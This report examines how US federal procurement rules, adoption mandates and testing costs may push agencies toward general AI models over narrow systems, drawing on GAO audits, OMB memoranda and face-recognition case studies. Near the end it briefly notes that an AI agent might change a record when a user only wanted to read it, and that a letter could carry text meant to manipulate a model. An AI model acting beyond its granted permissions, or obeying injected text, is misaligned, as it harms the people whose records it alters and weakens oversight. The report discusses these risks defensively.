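# How procurement incentives push public agencies toward general AI models over narrow systems

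## General models, narrow systems and how agencies buy them

Public agencies often buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Procurement rules govern how an agency states what it needs, finds sellers, compares their offers, signs a contract and oversees the work. In the United States, federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

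An agency that wants to use AI can sometimes choose between a general-purpose model and a narrow system. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks, while a narrow system is built and tested for one. One hypothesis is that purchasing rules, prices, the duty to review certain products and later dependence on vendors push agencies toward the general model, even where the narrow system would be safer and easier to verify. Some rules favor narrow systems, though, and the general model is sometimes the better purchase.

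### Narrow, general and confined

General models and narrow systems differ in how developers train them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a task-specific system as one that begins with a defined task. The developer gathers examples that pair an input with the correct answer, then trains the system to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also get new cases right. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, an example in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), is narrow in this sense. It is a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, fitted to historical child welfare records, and it scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20.

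Developers train general-purpose models by self-supervision rather than for a specific task. For a language model, this means hiding words in ordinary text and having the model fill them in. To do that well, the model has to form some internal representation of language, which people can then use for tasks the model wasn't trained to do. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's common purchasing, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can use several such models for chat and administrative work.

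Wang and colleagues treat general-purpose AI models as usually, but not necessarily, having billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They still count a general model as general-purpose after a developer trains it further to make one kind of prediction. Rystrøm and colleagues draw the same boundary between general and narrow systems.

A narrow system can still be opaque. Auditors can see from the Allegheny formula which variables raise a score. The Transportation Security Administration's face-matching software also does a single task, but it uses neural networks, whose learned logic even experts struggle to inspect. Both systems have a fixed task to test against, and Wang and colleagues consider general models harder to evaluate because they lack one.

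A product that looks specialised may still run on a general model. Other companies can come between the model's developer and the agency. Adapters tune the model for a field, and integrators build it into an application. If the application lets the model do only one defined task, the result is a confined deployment. Two products in GAO's audit are probably confined deployments, though GAO does not name the model behind either one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative tool that helped draft hazard mitigation plans, and GSA has a chatbot that answers questions about building maintenance.

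How well a model is confined to a task depends on the software around it, and a stated purpose is not enough. New York City's MyCity chatbot was meant only to guide business owners through local rules. It ran on outside general models, took questions in ordinary language, and wrongly suggested that employers could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of testing for that specific task. Restricting the model more tightly can give the agency a defined task to test, but the agency still relies on a model that someone else trained and that it cannot fully inspect or control.

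### A federal purchase, step by step

Two sets of rules matter most. The first is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main purchasing rulebook for executive agencies, which is being rewritten. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that eight of 12 planned rulemakings were under way by September 2026, with no date for final rules. Nearly all agencies already work from interim text. The second, which is specific to AI, is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. It covers contracts whose solicitations went out from the end of September 2025 onwards, and excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

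**Requirement.** A programme office, such as the one that processes veterans' claims, decides it needs something. OMB directs the agency to bring in a cross-functional team with expertise in areas such as security, privacy, law and budgeting. The agency must also identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and make a first judgement on whether any is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output would be a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. The programme office is responsible for its mission and is under time pressure. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that awarding a contract under the ordinary rules can take two years.

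**Market research.** Programme staff and the contracting officer, the official with legal power to commit the government, then look at what companies sell. OMB wants them to look beyond familiar vendors and, where practicable, to see products demonstrated in conditions close to real use, but it sets no measure of how well they do this. Government Executive's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026) reports that the FAR rewrite would merge the part on market research into the part on acquisition planning. Some purchases skip most of this research. The vendor offered GSA's maintenance chatbot as an extra with its tracking software, and GSA had never written a requirement for one.

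**Contract route.** The contracting officer can order from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, use another existing contract, or run a new competition. The Defense Department and some other agencies can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which fall mostly outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The rewritten FAR *Part 1* (2025) gives contracting officers "wide latitude to exercise business judgment". Its guiding principles for the whole system include meeting the agency's mission first, recognising the value of time, and buying commercial products instead of government-unique ones as far as possible. These principles leave officers free to choose but give them a reason to prefer products that are quick to buy and already on the market.

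**Evaluation of offers.** In a competitive negotiated purchase, one person, the source selection authority, picks the winner. By default this is the contracting officer, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.303 Responsibilities*, part of the codified text that the rewrite is replacing. Some agencies assign larger decisions to more senior officials. At the Commerce Department, under *Subpart 1315.3* of its own rules, the head of the operating unit selects the source in purchases of $10 million or more. The source selection authority must choose the best value for the government and may use only the factors that the solicitation lists. This seems to make the drafting stage more important, because if ease of verification is not a listed factor, an evaluator who thinks a narrow system would be easier to check cannot give it credit for that. OMB also requires agencies to test the products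 on offer "to the greatest extent practicable".

**Award.** Only a contracting officer can sign the contract. Before signing, the officer must make sure that it is lawful and has the necessary clearances, and that funds are available. The officer must also treat bidders fairly and consider specialists' advice where appropriate. For AI, OMB also requires terms on data rights, privacy, ongoing testing and protection against vendor lock-in, where switching costs so much that the buyer stays with a vendor it would otherwise leave.

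GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2021) found that procurement leaders at six of the largest agencies managed their organisations mainly by process measures, such as how much business went to small firms. They relied less on measures of results, such as the quality of what was delivered or how satisfied its users were. By mid-2026, GAO considered its recommendation on balanced measures met at the Department of Homeland Security and partly met at the Navy and NASA, but still open at the Army, the Air Force and VA. The Army tracks the number of days from an accepted contract request to an award. Another GAO review found that the median time from solicitation to award across the Defense Department generally fell between fiscal years 2019 and 2022 for contracts and orders above $250,000.

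Those figures describe how leaders manage whole offices, and an individual officer's appraisal may differ. Still, an office that tracks its lead times has a reason to prefer whatever it can buy fastest. That could be a general model, but a narrow product already on the Schedule might be just as fast.

**Authorization to operate.** Before an agency switches on an AI system that runs as one of its information systems, a senior official must formally accept the security and privacy risk. The *Risk Management Framework*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives accountability as the purpose of this step. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as the one who assumes responsibility for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk to the agency's operations, its assets and individuals. The official therefore has a strong interest in avoiding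 a breach and much less to gain from a slightly more accurate product.

During monitoring, the contracting officer enforces the contract's terms, while programme staff and technical experts watch how the system performs. OMB requires contracts that let the agency test the system regularly, for instance every quarter. When the agency runs its own independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which OMB says the vendor should not have access to. Agencies should also periodically review the system's value to them, including its comparative effectiveness, risks and running costs. This review is about the closest the memorandum comes to the choice between general models and narrow systems, and OMB does not instruct agencies at any step to compare the two for the same job.

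**Renewal.** Federal contracts often include options to extend, and the contracting officer signs any extension. OMB's requirements apply to options that agencies exercise after the memorandum's start date, so extending an older contract can bring it under the newer rules. Where practicable, agencies should have criteria for ending a system's use, such as a change in cost, need or performance. VA retired SoKat, a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Officials involved told GAO that they had not written down what they learned, although VA has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

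### Three claims inside the hypothesis

The hypothesis joins together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that the incentives favour general models. The test is whether the people described above save time, money or paperwork by choosing a general model for a job that a narrow system could also do. For example, a rule that favours commercial products supports the claim only if general models are more likely than narrow systems to be commercial products, and plenty of narrow software is commercial too.

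Whether agencies' purchases reflect those incentives is a separate question. A growing share of general models in the federal record would be consistent with that influence but would not establish it, because agencies have other reasons to buy these models. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that an agency can adopt a general-purpose system without specialised AI engineers. An office without such engineers might well buy one under any purchasing rules. Good evidence would show that a purchase changed with the rule, the price or the review while the need stayed the same. Confined deployments also make general models harder to count, since a record that gives only a product's purpose may not show that the product uses one.

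The hardest claim to establish is that some of these purchases are less safe than the narrow alternative would have been. Establishing it requires comparing the general model, on the same task, with a narrow product that the agency could really have bought. The MyCity chatbot is a general model that failed at a public job, but its failure does not show how a narrow system would have performed. Apart from a search page or a hand-written tree of questions, it is not obvious which narrow system could have taken free-form questions about city regulations.

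### What GAO audited

GAO's April 2026 audit is the fullest official look at how federal agencies buy AI. From October 2024 to April 2026, GAO studied which approaches agencies use to acquire AI, what difficulties they meet, and how ready they are to share what they learn. It examined 13 acquisitions at four agencies (the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA) and analysed 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025. It also interviewed officials at those agencies and at the Department of Commerce.

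GAO chose the 13 to cover different kinds of AI, commercial and custom products, different contract types and stages, and some high-impact uses. It found civilian candidates in public inventories and news reports, and went through a classified list of more than 200 AI activities with defence officials. GAO describes four of the 13 as generative AI: USAi, the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT, and the FEMA and GSA tools that look like confined deployments. Most of the others are closer to narrow systems, such as software that detects seizures in VA patients. GAO chose the sample for variety and calls it nongeneralizable, so four out of 13 is not an estimate of how much of federal AI buying is generative.

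From the interviews GAO drew six areas of difficulty:

- access to subject matter experts
- protection of government data and intellectual property rights
- traditional acquisition time frames and contract approaches
- definition of requirements and contract terms
- early testing and continuous evaluation
- AI pricing and overall cost

All five agencies reported trouble in all six areas. Their agreement is a little less striking because GAO started from problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked the list with each of them. GAO also found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined required staff to collect lessons from AI acquisitions systematically. It recommended that all four do so, and they agreed.

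The audit was not designed to compare general models with narrow systems. It includes no pairs of products for the same task and does not measure which purchases turned out safer. GAO says it is too soon to tell which buying approaches work best in which circumstances. The 44 contracts predate both OMB's memorandum and OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals with technology companies. GAO also looked at the well-publicised deals of 2025, but in less depth.

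## What can be verified about each kind of system

An agency must be able to test both the narrow system and the general model on the intended job to show that the narrow system would have been the safer purchase. Wang and colleagues give three reasons why narrow systems are easier to test.

### Target, scope and reproducibility

The developer of a narrow system usually holds back some of the collected examples and trains the system on the rest. The developer then runs the finished system on the held-back examples and counts how often its output matches the recorded answer. This test directly measures the task the system was trained to do. Evaluators can describe the limited range of inputs the system will receive and draw test cases from it. A second evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics can reproduce the result.

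General-purpose models lack all three properties. A language model is originally trained to predict missing words, which isn't what any agency wants to buy, so evaluators test broad capabilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues consider the link between these scores and real work "often quite tenuous", partly because the questions seldom resemble what people use the models for. The models' scope is open because they have so many possible uses. Results are harder to reproduce because a new prompt or fine-tuning can change how the same model behaves, even on what looks like the same task.

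NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet, because AI services are so varied and complex. A universal test would have to work for both a seizure detector and a chatbot. The officials were speaking of AI in general, so their remark isn't evidence against general models in particular.

Wang and colleagues focus mainly on regulation, where someone may have to judge a model before anyone knows what it will be used for. They cite California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047, which would have made developers assess a model's capacity for critical harm before releasing it. A purchasing agency with a specific task in mind is in a better position. Suppose a benefits office wants software to sort incoming letters into 12 categories. It has a target (the right category), a fairly well-bounded scope (the letters it receives) and a store of old letters that staff have already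 sorted. It can test a general model on those letters in the same way as a narrow classifier. Those tests no longer suffice if staff start using the model for other things or the vendor changes it.

The agency still has to validate the system, which means testing whether it does the agency's particular task well enough on the kind of data it will process in use. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies may be tempted to rely on a provider's general benchmarks instead.

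### How many cases a test takes

Suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that a system gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong. It draws n cases at random, runs them and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The agency needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

To be 95% confident that a system gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong, an agency needs to test it on 299 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. If staff use a general model for 20 jobs, the agency needs 299 cases for each, or 5,980. If the vendor releases four versions in a year and the agency tests each one in full, it needs 23,920. At ten minutes to mark each answer, this would take almost 4,000 hours, roughly two people's full-time work for a year.

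Testing a general model on 20 jobs would take 5,980 cases, and so would testing 20 narrow systems on the same jobs. The general model is harder to verify because staff can use it for a 21st job that nobody has tested, and because a single update can put all 20 results in doubt.

Narrow systems also need retesting when their software or data change. FEMA used a narrow model to find damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters. Officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected further errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. A narrow model used across 20 very different regions could need as many test cases as a general model with 20 uses.

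The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent. Three hundred letters written from the same template would tell the agency much less than 300 unrelated ones.
- The cases are representative of what the system will meet in use.
- Someone can mark each answer right or wrong, which is easy for a category and hard for a drafted plan.
- All errors count equally, so a misfiled letter weighs as much as a wrongly stopped benefit.

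A test that allows no failures can also reject systems that meet the agency's requirement. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the agency's limit, would get through 299 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. If the agency allows one error, it needs 473 cases. To show an error rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 cases with no failures.

The 95% confidence also applies to each job separately. If a model's true error rate were exactly 1% on all 20 jobs, it would have about a 64% chance of passing at least one of the tests by luck. To be 95% confident about all 20 jobs, the agency could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk among them. The agency would then need 597 cases per job, or 11,940 for each version.

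### Face recognition as a worked example

NIST's face recognition evaluations show what testing can achieve when the task is well defined. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them under the same conditions. In a one-to-many search, the algorithm compares a new photo with a gallery of stored ones and gives each comparison a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and only stored photos that score at or above it count as possible matches.

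NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two kinds of error. A miss happens when the person is in the gallery but the search doesn't return them at or above the threshold, and a false alarm happens when the person isn't in the gallery and the search returns somebody else. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so either rate means little without the other. Similarity scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale, so an agency can't reuse one product's threshold for another.

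Even for face recognition, the right measure depends on the use. When a detective will look through the candidates, NIST considers it appropriate to check whether the right person ranks near the top, without applying a threshold. For aircraft boarding, where few people will check the matches and false alarms must be rare, it recommends using results at a high threshold.

The best reported error rates for face recognition are very low. NEC (2026), a Japanese technology company, cites NIST's February 2026 results in reporting an error rate of 0.06% for its algorithm in searches of a gallery of 12 million people. CIOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing* describes the equivalent 2025 figure as the miss rate with false alarms held at 0.3%. If the 2026 figure was measured the same way, the algorithm misses about six of every 10,000 people who are in the gallery and returns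 a stranger in about three of every 1,000 searches for people who are not.

By August 2026 a French competitor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), was reporting first place in the 12-million-person test. It also said it had cut its errors in searches of border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. Both companies were announcing their own success, and IDEMIA gave no error rates. Still, a new company seems to have taken the lead within six months, so the best narrow product can become outdated quickly too.

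Measuring such small rates takes a lot of data. Showing a miss rate below 0.06% by the method above would take 4,992 searches without a miss. NIST's test of differences between demographic groups uses 858,098 search photos of 654,431 people, far more than most agencies could assemble for their own tasks.

That test compares eight groups, divided by sex and region of birth. In one example, the false alarm rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. The gallery contains about 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gives the algorithm more chances to pick the wrong person, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. NIST cautions that the rates do not generalise to other galleries, because they depend partly on who is in the gallery.

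Police photos are often much worse than test photos. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces and gradually degraded them by changing the contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution. They searched for each face in a gallery of 167. Misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False alarms were most common near the original quality, perhaps because degrading an image also hides chance resemblances between strangers. Error rates were consistently higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women. The tests used one open-source algorithm and a very small gallery, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of the size of errors in a commercial police system.

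A test of the algorithm also leaves out the people who use it. Cuellar and colleagues cite a media investigation that found some officers treated the software's output as conclusive, in one case calling an unverified match a "100% match".

### When a verifiable system is still unsafe

Being able to verify a system makes it safer only if someone runs the right test and acts on the result. British police have had a narrow system with a known fault for years. They use Cognitec's face recognition software to search about 19 million custody photos, and run around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested the version they use. At the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photo was in the set being searched, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

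The laboratory also found large differences in false alarms. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the rates at a lower threshold were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At that threshold, about 55 of every 1,000 searches for Black people who have no photo in the gallery would return someone else, compared with fewer than one for white people.

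*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct, so it is hard to say how much useful information the police gave up.

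Testing had found the fault and a setting that mostly fixed it, but the police went back to the old setting. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, they were also running version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run without significant demographic differences, and planned to try it in operation in early 2026. Trained staff review every possible match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

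False face recognition matches have harmed people in the United States. Cuellar and colleagues cite the Innocence Project's count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six involving Black people who were wrongfully accused. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a more recent count of over a dozen wrongful arrests after police relied on face recognition. These counts can't be turned into a rate without the number of searches police ran, but they show that a system with a single, well-tested task can contribute to jailing an innocent person.

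GAO records that VA retired its suicide-risk tool, SoKat, before it entered production. A failure at that stage can waste money, but this one did the public much less harm because crisis responders had never come to depend on the tool.

Some narrow systems fail even though experts can read every rule in them. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the software that Florida, Texas and California used to decide who was eligible for public benefits. Programmers wrote its rules by hand, and its failures typically came from rules that they had coded incorrectly or that distorted the policy. A system tested against past decisions will also score well if it reproduces them perfectly, even if those decisions were unfair. Simple, readable models can often reach acceptable accuracy most easily by fitting the majority and neglecting unusual cases. An opaque model might treat people with unusual cases better.

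A narrow system with known faults can still improve on existing practice. Cuellar and colleagues list example miss rates of 0.06% for face recognition on good images and 7.5% for fingerprint comparison, with false positive rates of 0.0001% and 0.1% respectively. Critics have questioned the methods of the studies behind these figures, and the face recognition rates would be worse on poor images. But the team found that face recognition remained substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods in its hardest tests.

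### Which kind is more accurate?

None of these tests compares a general model with a narrow system on the same task. NIST ranks face recognition algorithms against one another, and the National Physical Laboratory evaluated one product. The tests show that people can measure narrow systems well, but not that narrow systems perform better. A general model could make fewer mistakes than a narrow system on the same task and still be harder to check.

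Either kind of system could plausibly do better. A narrow system learns from examples of the task itself, which should help most when the agency has many good examples and its cases don't change much. A general model already has broad knowledge of language and can handle free text, images and audio. It might do better where cases vary widely or the agency has few labelled examples. A comparison from one year may not hold in the next, because new models can change the result.

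Comparing two systems fairly takes more work than checking one against a fixed standard. If one system is wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 2%, the agency needs to test each on about 2,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both on the same cases halves the number the agency has to collect, and it needs fewer still if the systems tend to fail on the same ones.

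Officials from Maven, a military programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, told GAO that they awarded fairly small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before making larger purchases. An agency could test a narrow product against a general model in the same way. It would also need to count the work each system requires from staff, because a product that makes slightly more errors may be the better choice if staff can spot and correct them easily.

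### What an error can do

Two systems with the same error rate can carry very different risks. The Allegheny child welfare tool can give a family the wrong score, but the score will always be between 1 and 20. The agency can list every possible output in advance and decide what staff should do with each. A classifier can only make mistakes by assigning the wrong label, but that can still be serious, particularly if other software acts on the label automatically, for instance by stopping a payment.

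A general model that answers in free text has no fixed list of possible outputs. New York's MyCity chatbot could only produce text, but some of its answers encouraged employers to break the law. Agents can also use other software to carry out a series of steps. Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as a move from systems that produce outputs to systems that act, and argue that agencies need to be able to monitor agents and intervene while they are running. Estonia, for example, is upgrading Bürokratt, a government chatbot that originally followed hand-written rules, with a language model that will let it query the state's data systems to answer more complex questions.

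Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. The agent may notice and correct some of these mistakes. It may also take a step that nobody anticipated, such as changing a record when the user only wanted to read it, and a test of the expected task could easily miss this. Rystrøm and colleagues say that no current evaluation accurately measures how well agents can do administrative work.

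The access an agency gives an AI agent largely determines what the agent can do outside its task. If the agent's account can only read records, the agent can't change them through that account. The agency can test these permissions separately from the model, and they apply even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

### How much confinement restores

The benefits office could use a general model to sort its letters without giving staff a chatbot. The office's software would send the model each letter with the same instructions and accept only one of the 12 categories as an answer. If the model returned anything else, the letter would go to a person. With a clear task and limited outputs, the office could run the same 299-case test on this system as on a narrow classifier. A letter might contain text designed to manipulate the model, but at worst the model would choose the wrong category.

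Whether an agency can reproduce a test result depends on the contract and the settings. The agency needs to keep the same model version, instructions and software, and to know when the vendor changes any of them. Otherwise, a good test result may not apply to the product the agency now has. Commercial narrow systems need the same control, since their vendors release new versions too.

Limiting a system to a narrow purpose helps less with verification when the task is open-ended. GSA's building maintenance chatbot covers a limited subject, but people can phrase questions about it in countless ways, and some will ask about other things. FEMA's tool for drafting hazard mitigation plans had a defined purpose, yet two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a draft was good. An agency can still test such tools by having experts score a sample of outputs, but a result like "below 1% error"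 is hard to define.

Even a tightly confined model relies on its broader training, which the agency usually can't inspect. For instance, the agency may not know whether that training included public documents it plans to use as test cases, which could inflate the model's score. Using recent or unpublished cases would reduce this problem. Rystrøm and colleagues also note that when a test reveals bias, it is hard to tell whether it comes from the training data, the model's design or the prompts.

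Many narrow products have similar limits. The Home Office could measure the bias in Cognitec's software, but its practical remedies were to change the threshold, install a newer version or buy something else. An agency that confines a general model has much the same remedies, and can also rewrite the instructions. When the task has a short list of possible answers and the model version is fixed, a confined deployment should therefore be about as easy to verify as a vendor's narrow neural network, though both are harder to inspect than the Allegheny formula.

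## How adoption orders and vague requirements shape what is asked for

The way an agency describes what it needs can favour one kind of system before any vendor makes an offer. The benefits office has to write down its 12 categories, collect letters that staff have already sorted and decide how many mistakes it can accept before it can buy a letter sorter. It can buy a general assistant by asking for something that makes staff more productive and counting the people who need a licence. San Francisco gave nearly 30,000 city employees Microsoft's Copilot Chat on roughly this basis, for work such as drafting reports and summarising documents, according to Government Technology's *San Francisco Gives Thousands of City Staffers AI Access*.

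A broad purpose like this is often reasonable because office staff do many small reading and writing jobs, few of which would justify a separate purchase. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an audit of generative AI in government, found that 11 agencies reported 282 current or planned generative uses for 2024, and that 61% of these were for internal support, such as improving written communications and finding information. The same agencies had reported 32 generative uses a year earlier, so they were already turning to these tools before the adoption orders of 2025 and 2026.

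An office that also has a job in which mistakes have serious consequences risks leaving that job out of its requirements because the assistant seems to cover it.

### Orders to adopt AI

OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The purchasing memorandum is M-25-22, and OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. The White House (2025) announced them with a quote from Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for a "widening gap in adopting AI". In M-25-21, OMB directs agencies to "lean forward on adopting effective, mission-enabling AI" and to publish strategies that make adoption a priority. Each agency must also have a chief AI officer, whose duties include promoting adoption.

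These goals don't favour general models by themselves. OMB's definition of AI covers simple systems as well as complex ones, so an agency could make progress by buying seizure detectors. In one sentence, OMB also asks for agency policies that favour, where possible, models "built with less data, require less compute, and are inherently more explainable", which describes the Allegheny formula far better than ChatGPT. But the sentence sets no target, and an agency that ignores it can still report plenty of adoption.

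The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommends requiring agencies to give access and training, as far as practicable, to "all employees whose work could benefit from access to frontier language models". Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose models, so an agency can't meet this goal by buying narrow systems. The plan also proposes a toolbox, run by the General Services Administration, that would let any agency easily choose among several models.

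The access mandate is only a recommended action, and it doesn't stop an agency from also buying a narrow system. The government also concedes in the plan that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations. For the Defense Department, it recommends a list of priority workflows to automate, which at least starts from the work to be done.

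The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has made fast access to new models "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition." In a strategy signed in January 2026, the secretary ordered the department to arrange with vendors for their latest models to reach its staff within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud.

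The department may struggle to move that fast. In June 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported plans to add ChatGPT to the department's general AI platform. ChatGPT joined on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The delay is weak evidence about the 30-day goal, though, because adding a new vendor is probably slower than updating a model already on the platform.

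How the criterion applies to narrow systems is less clear. A system that a contractor builds for one Army task may never have a public release. Evaluators might decide that the criterion doesn't apply to it, or they might give it no credit for recency however well it does the job. The strategy's other primary criterion, a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", also seems designed for chatbots, because it concerns truthful answers to users' prompts, and software that finds vehicles in aerial images doesn't answer prompts. Still, five of the strategy's seven leading projects concern fighting or intelligence, where the department may well want narrow systems.

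The deadline also leaves little time for testing. At 299 cases per job and ten minutes per case, testing a general model on 20 jobs takes about 1,000 hours. The department would need about six full-time testers to finish within 30 days, unless the vendor gave it early access. One person could test a new version of a narrow system, which does only one job, in just over six working days. The secretary openly accepts some of this risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

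### What officials count

The secretary called adoption rates and delivery speed "decisive variables". He ordered the Department of War to measure usage and mission impact, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Mission impact could include error rates, depending on how officials define it, but they have mostly reported usage in public.

In September 2026, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quoted James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. About half a million seemed to use it almost every day. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed the 2 million figure to a top defence official. The two figures conflict, since one week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Neither figure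 measures how often the platform's answers were wrong.

Mazol compared the 1.7 million with the roughly 80,000 people in the department who had previously used generative AI, on what he called "homebrew, bespoke models". Those were chat tools too, so this growth doesn't show a general system replacing narrow ones. A better candidate for that is GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching defence policy, which the Department of War moved onto GenAI.mil in June 2026. Officials said the move would put the tool where all employees could reach it. They cited the platform's 1.6 million users and tens of millions of prompts, and said staff had cut many tasks from months to days. The tool may work just as it did before, but a platform's large user base can evidently draw specialised tools onto it.

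The number of people with access is an even weaker measure, because many of them may hardly use the tool. GSA officials told GAO that they wanted to pay for USAi based on usage because they did not expect most employees to use it extensively.

Time saved is a better measure than access, but it can hide errors. Suppose the benefits office receives 100,000 letters a year. Staff take a minute to sort each one and misfile 2% of them, and each misfiled letter takes 30 minutes to put right. Sorting and corrections together take about 2,670 hours. An automatic sorter that misfiles 5% of letters would eliminate the sorting time but require 2,500 hours of corrections. The office would save about 170 hours a year but misfile 3,000 more letters. If it measured only hours, it would count this as a success, even if some of those errors delayed people's benefits. This could happen with either kind of system,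 but an office that buys a classifier is more likely to have asked about its error rate.

Cost is starting to push some officials the other way. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he was worried about a shortage of computing capacity. According to Harper, Stanley wants the department to be more deliberate about choosing models that are "fit for purpose" and the right size for their use. Either a narrow system or a smaller general model could meet that description.

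### Who writes the requirement

Officials at all five agencies in GAO's 2026 audit said they had limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. Some considered these experts critical for defining requirements and judging vendors' proposals. A VA team buying software to help assess benefits claims struggled to set effective evaluation factors because it had too little technical expertise. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was buying a system to detect unusual network activity, a lack of data scientists and security experts delayed the work.

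These shortages probably push some offices toward general models. A manager can try a chatbot for an afternoon and form an opinion of it without knowing how to draw a fair sample of letters or what error rate to ask for. This is a poor substitute for validation, but the office can buy the chatbot without testing it any better.

GAO's evidence doesn't establish that this happens. The VA and cybersecurity teams both lacked experts and still went ahead with fairly specialised systems. But an office that gave up on a narrow system before writing a requirement would have left no contract for GAO to examine, so the audit would probably have missed the clearest cases.

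Vague requirements can also spoil the purchase of a narrow system. Maven, the Defense Department's target-finding system, had a fairly specific task from the start but no written standard for doing it well enough. The department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later told GAO that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for the work due each week because the contracts didn't clearly require it. They are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

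### AI that nobody asked for

Sometimes an agency gets AI without writing any requirement for it. GSA was choosing software to track equipment and got its maintenance chatbot as an unrequested extra, so it had no reason to ask whether a chatbot was the best way to answer staff questions, or how many wrong answers were acceptable.

GAO calls this a vendor-driven approach. Agencies can get upgraded capabilities faster, particularly when the product is commercial. But agencies that leave AI terms out of the contract run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, in which a system becomes less reliable over time. In an agency-directed purchase, officials plan the acquisition and write terms that reflect the agency's needs, but this can be slow.

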